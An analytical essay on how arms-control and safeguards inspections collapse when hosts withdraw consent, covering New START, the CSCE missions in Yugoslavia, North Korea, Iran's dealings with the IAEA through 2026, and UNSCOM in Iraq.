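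Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and within days the United States, Canada, Britain and the European Union closed their airspace to Russian aircraft. The United States and Russia still exchanged their regular data on nuclear forces on 1 March (Bugos, 2022, *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*). In June the United States decided not to renew the pause in inspections. On 8 August it notified Russia that it intended to carry out an inspection, and Russia responded by exempting all its facilities from inspection. Russia dates its response to 8 August, while the American journal dates it to 9 August.

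Russia relied on a clause in the New START protocol that, according to its foreign ministry, allows temporary exemptions "in exceptional cases and for purposes not inconsistent with the Treaty" (Interfax, *Russia making sites subject to inspections under New START temporarily unavailable*, 2022). The ministry promised to lift the exemption once the two sides had solved the problems that kept Russian inspectors from travelling.

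The United States replied that the clause was meant for specific conditions at specific facilities, and that Russia had not named any. The American reading is stronger. An accident at one base might justify keeping inspectors away from it for a few weeks, but exempting every base with no end date removes the right to inspect, which is hard to reconcile with a treaty that grants 18 inspections a year.

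In September the United States said it would not negotiate a successor to New START until inspections resumed (Bugos, 2022, *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*). By refusing inspections, Russia now risked losing a future treaty as well as access to American bases. The two sides planned to discuss the problem in Cairo in late November, at the treaty's joint committee, the Bilateral Consultative Commission. Russia called off the meeting shortly before it was due to start. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that "the decision was made at the political level". The treaty required the committee to meet within 45 days of the requested date, but Russia would not reschedule.

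On 31 January 2023 the State Department reported to Congress that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections and by failing to reschedule the meeting. President Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February that Russia was suspending its participation, though it would keep to the weapons limits. A week later Russia stopped sending data and most notifications.

New START has no provision for suspension (Bugos, 2023, *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*), so Russia relied on general treaty law. It claimed that the United States was trying to inflict a "strategic defeat" on it, and that this amounted to a fundamental change of circumstances. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties recognises this ground only if the parties did not foresee the change, and the change removes an essential basis of their consent and radically transforms their remaining obligations. The war made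 inspections more awkward for Russia, but it did not obviously transform the duty to host them or to count warheads.

Russia also accused the United States of a material breach, which can justify suspending a treaty between two states. The United States had converted 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52H bombers so that they no longer counted as nuclear, and Russia said it could not confirm the conversions. The State Department answered that the converted equipment could not use nuclear weapons and that Russia had a right to inspect it. Russia cited its doubts about the conversions to justify suspending the treaty, although such doubts would have been a good reason to resume inspections.

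The United States responded by withholding the same kinds of information and access that Russia was withholding. It did not send its data update on 30 March 2023, and on 1 June it stopped notifying Russia of the status and location of US missiles and launchers. It also revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrew, refused their pending applications and cancelled the clearance numbers for Russian inspection aeroplanes. The State Department called these steps countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break an obligation but that international law permits to bring another state back into compliance. They had to be proportionate and reversible, and the United States offered to undo them if Russia complied.

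Russia did not comply, and New START expired on 5 February 2026. The two governments had already extended it by five years in 2021, the most the treaty allowed.

### Could Russian inspectors still travel?

Russia's original complaint, in a foreign ministry statement of 8 August 2022, was that America's allies had closed their airspace to aeroplanes carrying inspectors and that transit countries had tightened their visa rules. The ministry did not say that the United States had refused anyone a visa. It argued that restarting inspections would give Washington "unilateral advantages", since American inspectors faced no such obstacles on their way to Russia. Some later accounts make the complaint sound broader. The American journal, for example, describes it as a complaint about American travel and visa restrictions.

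The airspace closures were real, and the treaty offered no remedy for them. Russia said it had raised the matter with the countries concerned and received no reply. If its inspectors had no way to travel, the complaint was fair, because Russia would have had to open its bases without being able to visit American ones.

The U.S. State Department's spokesperson, Ned Price, replied on 16 August that sanctions did not prevent Russian inspections, the Arms Control Association reported. The following March, the department's *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023) stated that Russian inspectors had the necessary visas, viable routes for their designated aeroplanes, and the option of taking commercial flights.

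The evidence for the American claim about visas is fairly good. The United States revoked Russian visas in June 2023, so it must already have issued some. It also denied pending applications, so some Russians were evidently still waiting, but Russia did not need everyone on its list to carry out one inspection.

The claim about routes is harder to check because the State Department did not say what the routes were and kept its discussions with Russia confidential (Bugos, 2022, *Russia Further Pauses New START Inspections*). Russian and American airspace meet at the Bering Strait, so a Russian aeroplane could in principle have avoided other countries if the United States had waived its flight ban. Inspectors taking commercial flights would have had to change planes abroad and might have needed a transit visa. The State Department's fuller statement came seven months after Russia's exemption,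 so it does not prove what was possible in August 2022.

The main weakness in Russia's case is that it did not try to send a team. The United States said it had been ready to host inspectors since June 2022, but Russia never announced an inspection. If it had, and an American ally had then turned back the aeroplane, Russia would have had a specific incident to support its complaint of unfairness. Russia could answer that announcing a trip without a route was pointless. But its statement did not cite a single rejected flight plan or visa application, and even a failed attempt would have taken little effort.

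Russia also gave reasons unrelated to travel. The August statement called the pandemic a paramount concern and cited more than 120,000 new cases a day in the United States. Igor Vishnevetsky, a Russian foreign ministry official, said he did not expect a quick American response, according to JURIST's *Russia halts nuclear arms inspections under New START treaty with US* (2022). By December the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was saying that the two sides could not discuss strategic stability while ignoring Ukraine. In February 2023 Russia's ambassador in Washington ruled out progress on arms control unless the United States changed its policy towards Russia, a demand that no air route or transit visa could have met.

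The war had also made hosting inspections riskier for Russia. Ukraine had tried to strike some of the bases that the treaty opened to inspection, and Russia accused the United States of helping with intelligence. Russia was also launching missiles at Ukraine from bombers of the types that New START counted. American inspectors at a bomber base might have seen damage or activity that would interest Kyiv. The State Department answered that inspections did not threaten Russia's security and that the treaty let each host protect the sites. That may be right, but Russia still had more reason to keep Americans away than in 2019.

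Russia therefore probably refused inspections mainly for political reasons, with travel barriers providing the occasion. Two outside analysts whom Bugos quotes also thought the suspension was political. One of them, Heather Williams, thought Russia had probably tried to use the treaty as leverage against American support for Ukraine. This judgement is firmer for the months after November 2022, when Russia cancelled the meeting at which it could have pressed its complaints about travel. It is less certain for August, when Russia was still offering to resume inspections once the travel problems were solved. The United States does not seem to have tested that offer by publicly proposing a particular route.

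### What each side could still learn

The inspections stopped almost three years before the exchange of data did, which makes it possible to separate the two losses.

| Source of information | March 2020 to February 2023 | After 1 June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | None | None |
| Data on forces and bases, twice a year | Both sides | Neither side, though the United States had published its totals in May |
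| Notices of changes in missiles' and launchers' status or location | Both sides | Neither side |
| Notices of ballistic missile launches | Both sides | The United States continued, and Russia had said it would too |
| Satellites and other national technical means | Both sides | Both sides |

Bugos counted 24,296 notices from the start of the treaty to 18 August 2022. The total had reached 25,449 by 1 February 2023, an increase of about seven a day. The notices helped with warhead counts as well as locations. For example, when a submarine went in for long maintenance and its missiles were removed, the other side could subtract their warheads from the deployed total.

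Satellites can locate missile silos and track submarines leaving port, but they cannot show how many warheads sit under a missile's nose cone. This limitation mattered because Russia's final declaration, in September 2022, reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one fewer than the treaty allowed. The State Department judged that Russia had probably stayed under the limit at the end of that year. For 2024, it reported that Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit for part of the year. It still had high confidence that there had been no large-scale violation and did not consider Russia's non-compliance a threat to national security.

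The United States could no longer estimate Russia's warheads as precisely, but it could still rule out a large build-up. The U.S. State Department acknowledged that inspections and data would not have removed all uncertainty about the number of warheads in 2024, but called them "uniquely valuable" for deciding whether Russia was under the limit. Inspections had also deterred false declarations, an effect that outsiders cannot measure.

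Russia lost its chance to check the converted submarines and bombers, but otherwise it probably lost less than the United States did. In May 2023 the American government published its totals, including 1,419 deployed warheads. Its public report for 2024 listed six Minuteman III missiles and eight Trident II first stages that it had eliminated that year, but gave no figures for Russia. A government that can learn this much about its rival from public reports has less to gain from inspections, and so less reason to host them. The same imbalance could weaken an agreement on AI data centres if one country published much more about its centres than the other.

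### Retaliation in kind

Reciprocity also gives each side an easy way to retaliate. In 2023 the United States could answer Russia by withholding the data, notices and visas it had been providing under the treaty, without needing a vote by other governments or a new sanctions law. Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser, said the measures would keep Russia from benefiting from a treaty it refused to obey. There is a good argument for this, because a state that keeps hosting inspectors and reporting when its partner does neither gives the partner little reason to resume.

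In this case the threat had little force. Russia had not announced an inspection for more than three years when the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas in June 2023, so Russia lost a right it was not using. The revocation also made it harder for Russia to return, because the United States could no longer say that Russian inspectors had visas and were free to come. It could say only that it would restore the visas if Russia complied first, while Russia wanted the United States to change its policy first.

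Withholding data hurt the United States too, even though Russia had stopped sharing it first. Each step left the two governments with less information about each other, and neither could easily reverse course without appearing to reward the other.

The United States retaliated only in part. It stayed within the treaty's limits on weapons and kept notifying Russia of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement and of major nuclear exercises under a 1989 one. Russia had also promised in February 2023 to keep sending launch notices. Announcing a test launch makes the other side less likely to mistake the missile for an attack, which protects the announcing government even if it receives no notices in return. A government that hosts inspectors gets some benefit from reassuring its rival, but much of what it gains is the right to send its own inspectors, so if it stops valuing that right,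 the other side has little left to threaten it with.

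## Withdrawing consent after inspections have begun

When Russia closed its bases to US inspectors in August 2022, none were there. A mission already under way loses more if the host withdraws consent. Its staff rely on the host for their safety, its cameras run on the host's electricity, and many of its findings depend on an unbroken record.

A host can end such a mission in four ways. It can let the mission's mandate expire, suspend cooperation indefinitely while the access agreement stays in force, expel the inspectors, or refuse access because of war or danger and promise to reconsider when the danger passes. A host that lets a mandate expire may have broken no promise, while one that expels inspectors while a treaty is in force almost certainly has. Suspensions and refusals based on danger are harder to judge, because the host usually says that it still accepts its obligations.

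### Yugoslavia lets a mandate expire

On 8 September 1992 the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), a forum of about fifty governments that later became the OSCE, deployed its first field missions. They went to Kosovo, Sandjak and Vojvodina, three regions of what remained of Yugoslavia after four republics had left. The monitors collected information on human rights abuses and tried to get the authorities to talk to local minorities. They needed the same permissions from the host as weapons inspectors do. The missions began with 12 people and grew to 20, half the number the CSCE had authorised, according to the CSCE's annual report (1993).

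The missions worked under a memorandum of understanding with the government in Belgrade, which declined to extend it after 28 June 1993. The OSCE's *First CSCE field operations deployed* recounts that the CSCE had suspended Yugoslavia in 1992, and that Belgrade said it would cooperate only if it regained equal status with the other members. The monitors had to leave by the end of July.

On 9 August the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 855 (1993)* by 14 votes to none, with one abstention. The Council called on Belgrade to reconsider, accept more monitors and guarantee their safety, but did not order these steps. Belgrade did not let the missions back in.

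Belgrade's refusal was hard to challenge legally because the memorandum had expired. Its condition for access, readmission, had nothing to do with how the monitors behaved. The other members had suspended Yugoslavia to punish it, but the suspension also gave it something to demand in return for access. International observers returned to Kosovo in larger numbers in late 1998, when NATO was threatening air strikes. Yugoslavia wasn't readmitted until November 2000, after Slobodan Milošević had lost power.

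The CSCE thought the withdrawal made a critical situation worse, and in their final report (1993) the missions credited themselves with helping to keep relative calm. Both are the CSCE's assessments of its own work, and open war did not break out in Kosovo for several more years, even without the monitors. The loss of information is easier to establish, since from mid-August CSCE staff were compiling weekly surveys of the three regions from Vienna.

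### North Korea's expulsions

North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors twice, first in 2002. Since 1994 the inspectors had monitored a freeze at Yongbyon, where North Korea had promised the United States it would stop producing plutonium. The deal broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of having a secret enrichment programme and fuel deliveries to the country stopped. That December, North Korean technicians broke the IAEA's seals and disabled its cameras, and the government ordered the inspectors out. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It then extracted plutonium from about 8,000 spent fuel rods that the IAEA had been monitoring, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

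Inspectors returned to North Korea in 2007 under a new agreement with narrower terms. In April 2009 the Security Council criticised a North Korean rocket launch, and North Korea ended all cooperation. The inspectors took down their own seals, switched off the cameras and left within days. North Korea carried out its second nuclear test the following month. In November 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a hall at Yongbyon with about 2,000 centrifuges and told them that construction had begun in April 2009.

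In both cases the seals and cameras gave other governments an early and unmistakable warning, but it did not help them stop North Korea. Expulsion also leads other governments to assume the worst. By 2009 this did North Korea little harm, because it was already boasting of its weapons. Iran has always denied wanting a bomb, so it has had good reason to choose measures short of expulsion.

### Iran's parliament and the IAEA's cameras

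Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran limited its uranium enrichment and accepted much more monitoring than its safeguards agreement required. It let the IAEA watch its centrifuge workshops and applied the Additional Protocol, which it had signed but never ratified. In return, the other governments lifted sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions.

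In November 2020 Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading Iranian nuclear scientist, died in an ambush that Iran blamed on Israel. Within days, parliament passed a law ordering the government to enrich uranium to 20% and, unless sanctions on Iran's banks and oil ended within about two months, to stop applying the Additional Protocol. Officials who failed to carry out the law risked prosecution. President Hassan Rouhani opposed it because he hoped to revive the 2015 agreement with President-elect Joe Biden.

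Iran's parliament had done something similar in 2005, when it passed a law requiring the government to stop voluntarily applying the Additional Protocol if the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council. The Board did so in February 2006, and Iran stopped applying the protocol the same month.

A deadline set by parliament can help a government's negotiators if it prompts the other side to act. In this case the deadline fell in February 2021, barely a month into Biden's presidency. Iran carried out its threat then, before Washington was ready to bargain over it, and talks on reviving the agreement began only in April.

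Grossi flew to Tehran just before the deadline and negotiated a compromise. Iran would stop applying the protocol but leave the cameras recording. It would keep the recordings and hand them over only if sanctions ended. Members of parliament called the arrangement illegal and voted to refer Rouhani to the judiciary. The arrangement lapsed that June. Iran later let technicians service the cameras but kept the recordings. In June 2022, after the IAEA's Board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites, Iran took down 27 of the cameras.

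Iran could argue that it was not obliged to allow these cameras, because it had accepted them under an agreement that the United States had already abandoned. In February 2021 it also stopped applying modified Code 3.1, a rule that requires it to tell the IAEA about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one, but its argument for this step was weaker. The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot drop the rule on its own, because its safeguards agreement allows such changes only by mutual consent.

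Cameras and seals give inspectors an unbroken record of where material and equipment have been since the last check, which the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge. A gap in that record can be impossible to repair. If Iran could make anywhere from 50 to 150 centrifuges a month, the IAEA's estimate of the total would be uncertain by 100 machines after one month without access and by 4,800 after four years. If the workshops then reopened, inspectors could measure the current rate of production but would still have to take Iran's word for how many machines had already left. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) states that the agency has had no access to the workshops since February 2021 and so can't provide any information on how many centrifuges Iran has.

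Remote monitoring needs the host's consent for as long as it runs, because the government can end it by removing the cameras, or by letting them run and keeping the recordings. In Iran, the dispute over recordings also gave the government leverage. The longer the cameras ran, the more useful the stored data became to the IAEA, and the more Iran could ask for in return.

### The strikes of June 2025 and a second law

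On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because it had failed to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the IAEA arranged to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the IAEA stopped its inspections with Iran's agreement. The United States struck three of the sites on 22 June, and the attacks ended on 24 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety.

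Parliament voted to suspend cooperation on 25 June, and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed the law on 2 July. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that the law suspends cooperation until Iran's Supreme National Security Council finds that certain conditions have been met. The conditions included the safety of Iran's nuclear sites and scientists and respect for its claimed right to enrich uranium. Grossi responded that a domestic decision did not alter Iran's international obligations, UN News (2025) reported.

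The law narrowed the government's room to bargain mainly by giving the Supreme National Security Council the decision on visits. The president chairs the council, but the speaker of parliament, the head of the judiciary and military chiefs also sit on it, and its decisions need the Supreme Leader's approval. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, could still negotiate with Grossi but could no longer promise that inspectors would be admitted.

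Iran's 2020 and 2025 laws also both set conditions that the IAEA had no power to meet, however well its talks with Iran went. The 2020 law called for relief from American sanctions, which only the United States could grant, and the 2025 law called for Iran's sites to be safe from Israeli and American attack, which only those two countries could ensure.

Parliament was only partly responsible for what followed. The council could have approved inspections whenever it liked, and it did approve some. The armed forces would probably have resisted inspections of the bombed sites even without the law, because Israel had just killed several of Iran's most senior commanders. But the law meant that Iranian officials no longer had to justify each refusal, because they could tell the IAEA that the matter was with the council.

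### The Cairo agreement

In August 2025 Iran and the IAEA discussed how inspections might resume. Iran's draft would have required the IAEA to apply for visits to undamaged sites "on a case by case basis". For damaged sites, Iran would send a report within a month of the arrangement's completion and then negotiate access with the IAEA. The safeguards agreement only requires the IAEA to give notice of an inspection, so the draft would have turned a right into a request that Iran could decline. The IAEA answered that the existing agreement still applied, though it was willing to adapt its methods to Iran's security concerns.

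Grossi and Araghchi signed a compromise in Cairo on 9 September. Iran agreed to report on the damaged sites and their nuclear material "at the earliest possible time", and the IAEA would continue to give notice of inspections at the other sites. Araghchi warned that Iran would treat the Cairo deal as finished if the United Nations' old sanctions returned. Britain, France and Germany brought them back at the end of September, using a procedure in the 2015 agreement.

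The IAEA's November 2025 edition of *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* shows that the Cairo agreement had produced little access. On 10 and 11 September, the IAEA gave notice of 11 inspections at undamaged sites in Tehran and Isfahan. Iran at first allowed inspectors into only one of those facilities, a research reactor in Tehran. They later visited three more in Tehran and the three units of the Bushehr nuclear power station. By 12 November, they had been to seven of the 13 undamaged facilities and were on their way to Isfahan. They had not visited any of the bombed sites, and Iran had not sent the report on them. Iran wrote to the IAEA on 11 November that any cooperation depended on the Supreme National Security Council's decision.

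On 20 November the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, for a resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium. The same day, Iran told Grossi that the Cairo agreement was terminated. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iran had already publicly called the deal void but had not formally notified the IAEA. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, complained that the resolution treated the situation as normal, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board demands Iran report uranium stocks, grant inspectors access to facilities* (2025). He also said that Iran had opened "all unaffected facilities", which was more than the IAEA had counted the week before.

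The timing supports Iran's claim that criticism from the Board damages cooperation, and Iran had also reduced cooperation after such criticism in 2006 and 2022. But Iran had already gone ten weeks without delivering the promised report before the Board voted. The vote probably lost inspectors some visits to undamaged sites, where access had been slowly widening, but little access to the places that held most of the uranium.

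### The war of 2026 and the referral

In January 2026 the IAEA warned Iran that, without reports and access, it could not conclude that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. Iran replied on 2 February that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped its inspections once more.

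Inspectors returned to Bushehr in early June. Later that month the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in Islamabad that Grossi said required access for inspectors. Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. No final deal followed, and Iran says the United States broke the memorandum three weeks later and resumed its attacks.

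On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the resolution, which passed by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia, China and Niger voted against it. The referral was based on a breach the Board had found in June 2025, before the war. This gave the sponsors a firmer case than Iran's wartime refusals would have, because Iran could not blame the war for the breach.

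*IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy* (2026), by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, explains that the referral does not itself impose sanctions or authorise force. After the 2006 referral, the Security Council took ten months to impose sanctions, and Russia and China voted for them. In 2026 both could be expected to veto new ones. Ali Vaez, an Iran specialist at the International Crisis Group, called the referral vote "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

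Iran had threatened to retaliate, but it did not close Bushehr to inspectors. Its foreign ministry spokesman said in November that inspectors had been there a few days earlier. Bushehr is an easy site to keep open because it is a power station that runs on Russian fuel, and Iran has little there to hide. The visits let Iran say that it is still cooperating, but they don't help the IAEA find the enriched uranium.

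### What the IAEA no longer knows

Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost daily, according to *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026), an article in the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat about the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026. According to that report, the agency could no longer track most of Iran's nuclear material.

| | Last known position | Position in November 2026 |
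|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched up to 60% | 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg | Amount, form and location unverified |
| Other enriched uranium | 9,434 kg on 13 June 2025 | Amount, form and location unverified |
| Centrifuges | Workshops open to the IAEA until February 2021 | Number unknown |
| Isfahan enrichment plant | Declared on 12 June 2025 and never inspected | Exact location and contents unknown |

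Iran's 440.9 kg of enriched uranium causes the most concern. The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. At 60% enrichment, the full 440.9 kg would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235 (440.9 × 0.6), enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA aims to check such material every month, but by mid-November 2026 it had not done so for 17 months.

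The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site. Grossi said in March that a significant amount was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. In February the agency had told Iran that satellite images showed vehicles regularly coming and going around the tunnel entrance. The images couldn't show what, if anything, the vehicles were carrying.

If inspectors returned and Iran presented 300 kg of its declared stock, the IAEA could measure that amount accurately but would still have to work out whether the rest lay under rubble or in a hidden store. Iran itself may not know where every container is. The declared stock was a fixed quantity when inspections stopped, so a careful count could still account for most of it, but nobody ever made such a count of the centrifuges produced after February 2021.

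The new plant at Isfahan shows how an earlier loss of access can make a later one worse. Iran had stopped applying modified Code 3.1, which would have required it to give the IAEA the plant's design when it decided to build the plant. Instead, the IAEA learned of the plant one day before the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency was "increasingly concerned" that Iran had not let it inspect the plant or see the plans, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

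None of this proves that Iran has diverted uranium to a weapon. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* quoted the IAEA as saying that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". Iranian officials often reply that the IAEA has never reported the diversion of a single gram. Both statements can be true, but the lack of any reported diversion is less reassuring when inspectors can't weigh the material.

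### Iran's reasons and the IAEA's answer

Iran made its fullest legal argument on the day of the referral. Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, told the Board that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible". He cited the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, specifically its rules on impossibility of performance and fundamental change of circumstances. Russia had used the second rule against New START. Najafi added that the IAEA had suspended verification first, when it withdrew its inspectors in June 2025. He said Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended its safeguards obligations" but was unable to perform them.

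Najafi did not mention the July 2025 law that had explicitly suspended cooperation. The omission made legal sense, because Iran could not use a domestic law as a defence under international law, even though that law bound its government.

Iran also fears that inspections would help its enemies choose targets. *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), a Jewish Press editorial hostile to Iran, reports that in November 2026 Iran's mission in Vienna claimed that attackers could use the information inspectors gathered. This fear is reasonable even if every inspector is honest, because the report that the IAEA wants would state where the surviving uranium is, and the IAEA reports to a Board on which the United States sits. Iran had already rejected two inspectors who took pages describing the inside of its Fordow plant to Vienna in May 2025, a few weeks before the United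 States bombed the plant. The IAEA called the removal of the pages an oversight and said that they did not compromise the plant's security.

The Jewish Press argued that openness would be Iran's best protection against attack. Iran can answer that Israel attacked in June 2025 even though Iran was receiving inspectors almost daily. But secrecy has not protected Iran since then, and uncertainty about its 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium gives its enemies a reason to strike again.

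The IAEA argues that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it "under any circumstances". Grossi repeated at the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The agency concedes that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, but insists that this calls for new practical arrangements within the agreement and that Iran must in any case report on the bombed sites without delay. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in November the four Western governments, citing Grossi, told the Board that no technical obstacle prevented access and that inspectors had long been ready to return.

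The IAEA's position that safeguards cannot be suspended "under any circumstances" is probably too strong, because general treaty law allows a state to suspend an obligation that has become temporarily impossible. Iran's claim of impossibility is convincing for a bombed enrichment hall while air strikes continue, but much weaker for undamaged laboratories. In February 2026, before the second war, the IAEA offered to examine the design of the Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran, and Iran did not accept. Inspectors also went to Bushehr in June, after an attack had damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor, which shows that Iran could arrange a visit under threat when it wanted to.

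Iran therefore seems to have judged access too dangerous to its own security, rather than impossible as it claims. Its letter of 2 February came close to admitting this when it called normal safeguards inconsistent with "Iran's essential security considerations". Many governments at war would make the same judgement. But the safeguards agreement has no clause that lets a host close its sites for that reason, and if it did, the host could decide how long the danger lasted.

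### Iran's conditions in November 2026

The IAEA asked for less in its November report than in its earlier ones, encouraging Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that could lead back to normal inspections. At the Board meeting on 19 November, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", while Najafi said that holding Iran responsible for the disruption amounted to blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV.

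Ten days later Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections of sites under threat or attack while it refused to condemn the strikes on them (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). He also said that Iran had no objection to readmitting inspectors to all its sites as before the war, according to *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*, published by the online newsletter Savage Minds. The same article said that Iran refused to discuss its nuclear programme with the United States until the war formally ended. At the beginning of December inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites.

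The IAEA could in principle issue a condemnation, whereas it could not meet the conditions in the laws of 2020 and 2025. Grossi had partly done this in June 2025, when he told the Board that nobody must ever attack nuclear facilities and recalled resolutions that treat such attacks as violations of the United Nations Charter. But Iran wants him to condemn these particular strikes. If he did, he would risk losing US support and might gain nothing, because Eslami did not promise that inspections would follow.

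## Inspections imposed by the Security Council

Iran could keep inspectors away from its bombed sites because no other government could make it admit them without another war. The UN Security Council had more power to compel Iraq in April 1991, just after an American-led coalition had driven the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. The Council used its authority under Chapter VII of the UN Charter to order Iraq to accept inspections. But Iraqi officials still controlled the roads, gates and keys, and Iraq obstructed the inspectors in several ways over the next twelve years.

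### The terms of 1991

*United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991) required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and anything it could use to make a nuclear weapon. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it held and where. A new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect the chemical, biological and missile sites, and the IAEA would inspect the nuclear ones. UNSCOM could also select sites for inspection that Iraq had not declared. The ban on Iraqi exports, chiefly oil, would last until the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed.

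The Council still made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq formally notifying it that Iraq accepted the terms. Iraq therefore consented, though under threat of renewed war. Under treaty law, an agreement obtained by unlawful force is void, but the Council had authorised this war, so Iraq could hardly use that argument.

In May 1991 the UN and Iraq exchanged letters on how the inspectors would work (United Nations, 1991). Iraq promised unrestricted entry and exit, with quick visas for both, and free movement inside the country without notice. UNSCOM could search any number of sites at once, copy records, interview people, photograph from the air and send samples abroad. Its commissioners had the immunities of diplomats, and its experts had those of other UN experts on mission. UNSCOM only had to tell Iraq the experts' names, and the letters gave Iraq no right to object to any of them. Hosts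 do have that right under safeguards agreements and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

UNSCOM still needed Iraqi cooperation to exercise these rights. In a March 1996 letter, Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, argued that a search could not start until the official in charge of a building arrived with the keys to its rooms, lockers and stores (Congressional Research Service, *Iraq-Kuwait*, 2003). Iraqis also flew on UNSCOM's helicopters. On 14 June 1996 the Iraqi pilot aboard one of them refused to let it fly over a military site he called sensitive, according to the chief inspector's report, circulated by the United Nations (1996). In July Iraq insisted on choosing which officials UNSCOM could interview and setting the interview rules, so UNSCOM withdrew its team.

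### Weapons destroyed and weapons hidden

Iraq cooperated well in destroying the chemical weapons it had declared. Between June 1992 and May 1994, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of most of them at Muthanna, Iraq's main chemical weapons plant. Iraq built the two disposal units there, and UNSCOM praised the Iraqi staff. By October 1996, more than 480,000 litres of chemical agent and 28,000 munitions had been destroyed, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1996).

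Iraq was much less honest about what it hadn't declared. For four years it denied that it had made biological weapons. UNSCOM interviewed more than 50 Iraqis and compared the growth media Iraq had acquired, which laboratories use to culture bacteria, with the uses Iraq could account for. In February 1995 it told Iraq that the declarations were false. Iraq admitted to an offensive programme on 1 July but denied putting the agents into weapons. It admitted to that in August, after Hussein Kamel, the general who had run its weapons industries, fled to Jordan. Later that month it handed over a large collection of hidden documents at a chicken farm.

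In 1991 Iraq declared 48 missiles, which UNSCOM saw destroyed. In March 1992 Iraq admitted that it had hidden another 85, but said it had secretly destroyed them in July 1991. UNSCOM confirmed part of this claim from the remains, but could not account for everything because Iraq said it had not kept full records. The same gaps in the evidence could have existed whether Iraq had secretly destroyed all the hidden missiles or kept a few.

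### Sensitive sites in 1996

By 1996 UNSCOM suspected that the Special Republican Guard was moving hidden weapons and documents around Iraq. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM, called this a dilemma because the institutions that managed the concealment also guarded President Saddam Hussein and his family (United Nations, 1996). Iraq could therefore have two reasons to keep inspectors out of the same barracks, concealment and the president's security, and inspectors could not tell from a refusal which one applied.

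In March inspectors waited about 17 hours outside the Ministry of Irrigation in Baghdad, while Iraqi employees went in for a normal working day. The Council summoned Iraq's ambassador. Ekéus and Aziz negotiated by telephone, and the team got in. Aziz said the team found none of the missiles or documents it was looking for. Ekéus thought the Council's unanimity had been decisive, but said the delay raised doubts about whether Iraq had removed anything. Aziz answered that more than 50 inspectors had surrounded the building and that helicopters had watched it except during two short breaks for lack of fuel.

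Between 10 and 16 June, Iraq kept another team out of four of the six sites the team wanted to see. The Council unanimously demanded access on 12 June, and Iraq refused again the next day. Ekéus then flew to Baghdad, where he and Aziz signed a joint statement on 22 June. In it, Iraq promised immediate and unconditional access to all sites, and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's "legitimate security concerns".

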